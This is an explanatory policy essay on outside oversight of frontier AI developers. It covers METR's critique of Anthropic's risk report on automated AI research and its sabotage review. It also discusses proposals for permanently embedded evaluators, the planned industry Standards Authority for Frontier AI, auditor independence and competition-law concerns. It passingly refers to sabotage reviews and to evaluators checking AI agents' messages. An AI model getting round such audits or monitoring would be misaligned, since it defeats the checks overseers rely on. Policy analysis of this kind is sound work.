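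METR had stronger objections to the section on automated research in Anthropic's company-wide Risk Report of February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) questioned Anthropic's survey evidence, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. For example, AI might let each researcher do three times as much work without replacing any of them. A test of whether AI can replace researchers would miss this speed-up, even though the company could be producing more dangerous models much sooner than it had planned.

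The review applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview by the time METR published the review on 8 May, so even a fully accurate review would not have covered the model that mattered most.

METR was also reviewing a case that Anthropic had written rather than building its own. Such a reviewer can tell whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, but has few ways to discover evidence that the company left out. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's sabotage review among the first AAL-1 audits, a level at which auditors take most of a company's statements on trust. METR's objections still exposed weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning that would have been hard to establish from the public version alone.

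### Evaluators with permanent access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies permanently to verify safety measures as the work went on. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. Elon Musk suggested that competing developers test one another's models before release, as Fladgate reports. OpenAI and Anthropic had already tried such testing on some of their systems.

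Permanent access would solve the timing problem that weakened METR's review. An evaluator in the building in May could have asked about the agents' messages that week instead of waiting for the company to finish a report. Bank supervisors also keep examiners inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government and have its powers, while an AI evaluator may have only a contract with the company. The arrangement would be much stronger if the contract let the evaluator warn a regulator or the board when managers ignored a problem, and if the company could not end the contract because of a bad finding. Evaluators should also rotate, because people who work with the same colleagues for years tend to adopt their assumptions.

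### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Embedded evaluators would need standards to judge companies against. On 14 July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American-led body to write such standards, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA is private, but most American brokers who deal with the public must belong to it, and it can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA.

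That month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that the industry and the administration could soon agree on an AI version. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

By then the government's part in the plan had stalled. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

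They now plan to create the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) without government oversight. The original report, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan. The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by 4 December.

SAFA's intended functions seem fairly settled. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for auditors.

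The founders had not agreed on whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, already did some of this work, but according to 李, some members of the working group doubted it had the resources to keep up and wanted to add more tests. That would improve coverage but weaken SAFA's independence, because a body founded by the companies under test would both write the standards and judge the results.

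Membership was also undecided. Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, though SAFA could cover them later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks that SAFA itself would write. No one has set out what SAFA could do to a company that failed or refused a test. FINRA can stop a broker from doing business because the law makes membership compulsory, but a developer expelled from SAFA could still sell its models.

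Another problem is that the accord's six signatories are due to hire auditors by 31 December, which may be before SAFA has decided what qualifies someone to be an auditor.

### Auditors and the companies that pay them

A company that pays its auditor can hire a different one next year, which can give the auditor a reason to avoid unfavorable findings. Financial auditors have faced this problem for decades, and *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. It recommends that payment never depend on the audit's result, that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, and that people wait before moving between jobs at auditors and developers.

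These rules help, but the small number of frontier developers makes dependence hard to avoid. Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. A firm that audited only six developers, for equal fees, would get about 17% of its fees from each. It could take on other kinds of client, but its frontier work would still depend on the goodwill of those six companies.

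The more reliable remedy is to keep developers from choosing the auditors they pay for. For example, each developer could pay a fixed fee into a common fund, and an independent board could assign the auditors. The proposal requires payment from a source other than the developer at AAL-3, and it calls for progress towards such alternatives by the end of 2026. Under the accord, however, each company hires its own auditor.

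The auditors also need oversight. Brundage and his co-authors want a counterpart to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron to inspect the auditors of listed companies. SAFA could take on part of this role, but its reported candidates for scientific adviser show how few people are available. They include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation. METR could end up needing SAFA's approval, and OpenAI would have to follow SAFA's standards. Both advisers could withdraw from decisions that affected their own organisations, but SAFA has three founding companies, so those might be a large share of its decisions.

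### Scarce experts and secret information

An audit of a whole developer needs people who understand model testing, computer security, biological weapons and corporate governance. Many of the best qualified have worked for the companies they would audit and still own shares in them. The proposal would let former employees do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor. It also calls for recruiting university researchers and combining specialist groups with large accounting or security firms. It suggests limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, because a small organisation might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit.

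This would probably increase the number of auditors, but not quickly. A law requiring AAL-2 audits of every frontier developer next year might produce many poor audits. It would be better to start with the few leading companies, where a missed problem could do the most damage.

Developers reasonably fear showing outsiders their methods, and a thief could target the auditor to reach the developer. An auditor who works for several developers might also carry ideas from one to another. Companies planning a merger already deal with similar risks by letting a small team examine secret documents in a controlled room. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried software that lets both sides protect their secrets during an evaluation, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

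Confidentiality is therefore a better reason to control access than to refuse it. Under the proposal, an auditor who cannot see important evidence and gets no good explanation should count that against the company. The board would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair.

### Competition law and rules written by incumbents

Competition law restricts agreements among rivals, even those with a good purpose. If three developers agreed to delay their next models by two months, customers might wait longer and pay more, and a court might see little difference between the agreement and an ordinary cartel. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption so that companies could coordinate on safety. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that they could look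 like "moat digging", meaning that leading companies might use safety rules to keep competitors out.

Audits need much less coordination than a joint slowdown, because a company can hire an auditor or admit an embedded evaluator on its own. Shared testing methods are riskier, but less so if any developer can use them and each company still makes its own release decisions. The exemption therefore matters more to Amodei's wider plan than to auditing.

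Ferguson's worry about incumbents applies to SAFA. Its founders could write tests that suit closed models and large safety departments, then extend them to open-source rivals who had no part in the drafting. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety body, also doubted that another organisation would solve the problem. This person told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions to answer public concern.

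The founders can reply that their own models would be among the first tested, and that waiting for the government had already failed. Those are fair reasons to begin, but they don't justify letting the founders keep control of the standards. Brundage and his co-authors would put many people from outside the AI and auditing industries on the oversight board and have the government give final approval to its rules. SAFA could reserve seats for outsiders now, including developers of open models, but government approval depends on an administration that has so far left the companies to write the rules.
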